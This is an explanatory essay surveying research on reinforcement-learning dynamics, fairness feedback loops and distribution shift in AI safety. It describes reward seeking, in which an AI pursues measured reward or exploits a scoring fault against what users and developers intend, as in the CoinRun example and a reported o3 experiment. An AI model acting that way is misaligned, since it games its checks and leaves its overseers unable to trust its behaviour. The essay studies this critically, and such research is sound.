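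Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a model trait more common. The team checked it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

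This might happen because training on more environments gives less reinforcement to habits that help in only one of them. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 tasks, divided evenly among the environments. With 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one is reinforced on at most 100 tasks. With 100 environments, that limit falls to 10. A strategy that works in every environment can be reinforced on all 1,000 tasks in either case.

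*Physics of RL*, a post that studies the same question with a toy mathematical model, reaches a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still dominate by the end if training is diverse enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting probability against diversity. A toy model can't establish that real systems behave this way. Diverse training also removes narrow habits without determining which general strategies replace them, and a strategy that works everywhere need not be harmful. Arithmetic also carries over to many environments, as a reader pointed out in the post's comments, and the intended goal may too.

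Worst-case training can't settle that choice either. Suppose a version of CoinRun has three groups of levels and a coin worth 10 points. The coin is always at the end of the level except in the second group, where an agent that runs to the end touches it half the time. In the third group, a fault in the scoring program lets an agent collect 20 points without going near the coin. The table gives the regret of each strategy, assuming that the agents are otherwise equally skilled.

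| Strategy | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Faulty scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the end | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Get the coin | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Get points by any means | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only the first group of levels, all three strategies tie. Adding levels with the coin elsewhere rules out running to the end, as Langosco and colleagues found, but getting the coin and getting points remain tied. Adding the faulty levels breaks the tie in favor of getting points. This happens with any objective that compares strategies only by measured reward, because a perfect reward seeker by definition has the highest measured reward in every environment. Average reward is one such objective, but optimizing for the worst case gives a rare scoring fault as much influence as a common one. Requiring invariance across training environments doesn't prevent the problem, because seeking points leads to getting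 them in every training environment.

Evidence on whether current models become reward seekers is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat this on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so the two results neither confirm nor refute the prediction about variety.

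### Fairness as a route to social collapse

*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the Stanford Existential Risks Conference, connects fairness with catastrophic risk through a feedback loop that doesn't involve misaligned goals. For example, a biased sentencing model gives one group longer prison terms, which make it harder for members of the group to rejoin society and increase their chance of reoffending. Their new offenses then become training data for the next model. Biased models for hiring, credit and health care add to the disadvantage. In the paper's toy model, bias compounds, so if each generation of models increased it by 5%, it would be more than 2.6 times as large after 20 generations.

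Bohdal and colleagues suggest that the marginalized groups might protest, and might eventually turn to violence if institutions depended on the models and could not easily withdraw them. Together with other pressures such as climate change, this could lead to civil war, and civil wars in enough countries at once could endanger civilization. The researchers present this risk as an alternative to the usual concern about highly intelligent AI whose goals conflict with human values, and think both deserve attention.

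The early steps of this argument are better supported than the later ones. The feedback loop resembles the disparity amplification that Hashimoto and colleagues analyzed, which occurs only under some conditions. No comparable model supports the step from biased software to civil war in many countries at once, and Bohdal and colleagues give no probability for it. Even without that step, discrimination is bad enough to justify fairness research.

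Bohdal and colleagues also note that most fairness methods fail when the data change. Many domain generalization methods perform about the same as ordinary training, so the researchers see more promise in adapting each model to the setting where it will be used, even if only unlabeled data are available there.

### What counts as a safety problem

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* makes the broadest formal case for a link, partly by counting wide access to AI research as a safety issue. The survey pairs covariate shift with data pruning (training on a well-chosen part of a dataset) because in both cases a model learns from one distribution of inputs and must do well on another. Pruning makes training cheaper, so more researchers can examine advanced systems for dangers. This benefit is plausible but indirect, and cheaper training also helps people who have no interest in safety.

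The survey also pairs changes in group proportions with equal loss in every group and describes equal loss as the ultimate aim of Group DRO, which blurs the difference between parity and max-min fairness. None of its four main safety categories specifically covers systems that pursue unintended goals, although it acknowledges that many other safety issues exist.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 AI safety papers, mostly from safety laboratories and individual researchers. It highlights distribution shift as one of seven kinds of risk common to both fields. Safety researchers were more concerned with loss of performance, while ethics researchers often looked at loss of fairness.

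The safety and ethics literatures have been growing more alike, mainly because safety papers increasingly resemble ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may explain some of the recent convergence by making all papers sound the same. Their categories also depend on one author's judgment of the papers' titles and abstracts. Papers that share a topic don't necessarily share a method. Robustness was the most common type of remedy in the safety papers and fairness in the ethics papers, and the safety papers had little on understanding or reducing bias.

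The shared remedy that struck them most was work on learning human values and preferences. Critch had given preference learning 1/10 for helpfulness, the same score as robustness, because companies would develop it to sell products. *MaxMin-RLHF* applies a worst-case objective to preference learning when people disagree about what an AI system should do, so researchers in both fields could use preference learning to test whether protecting the worst-served users also makes a model safer.
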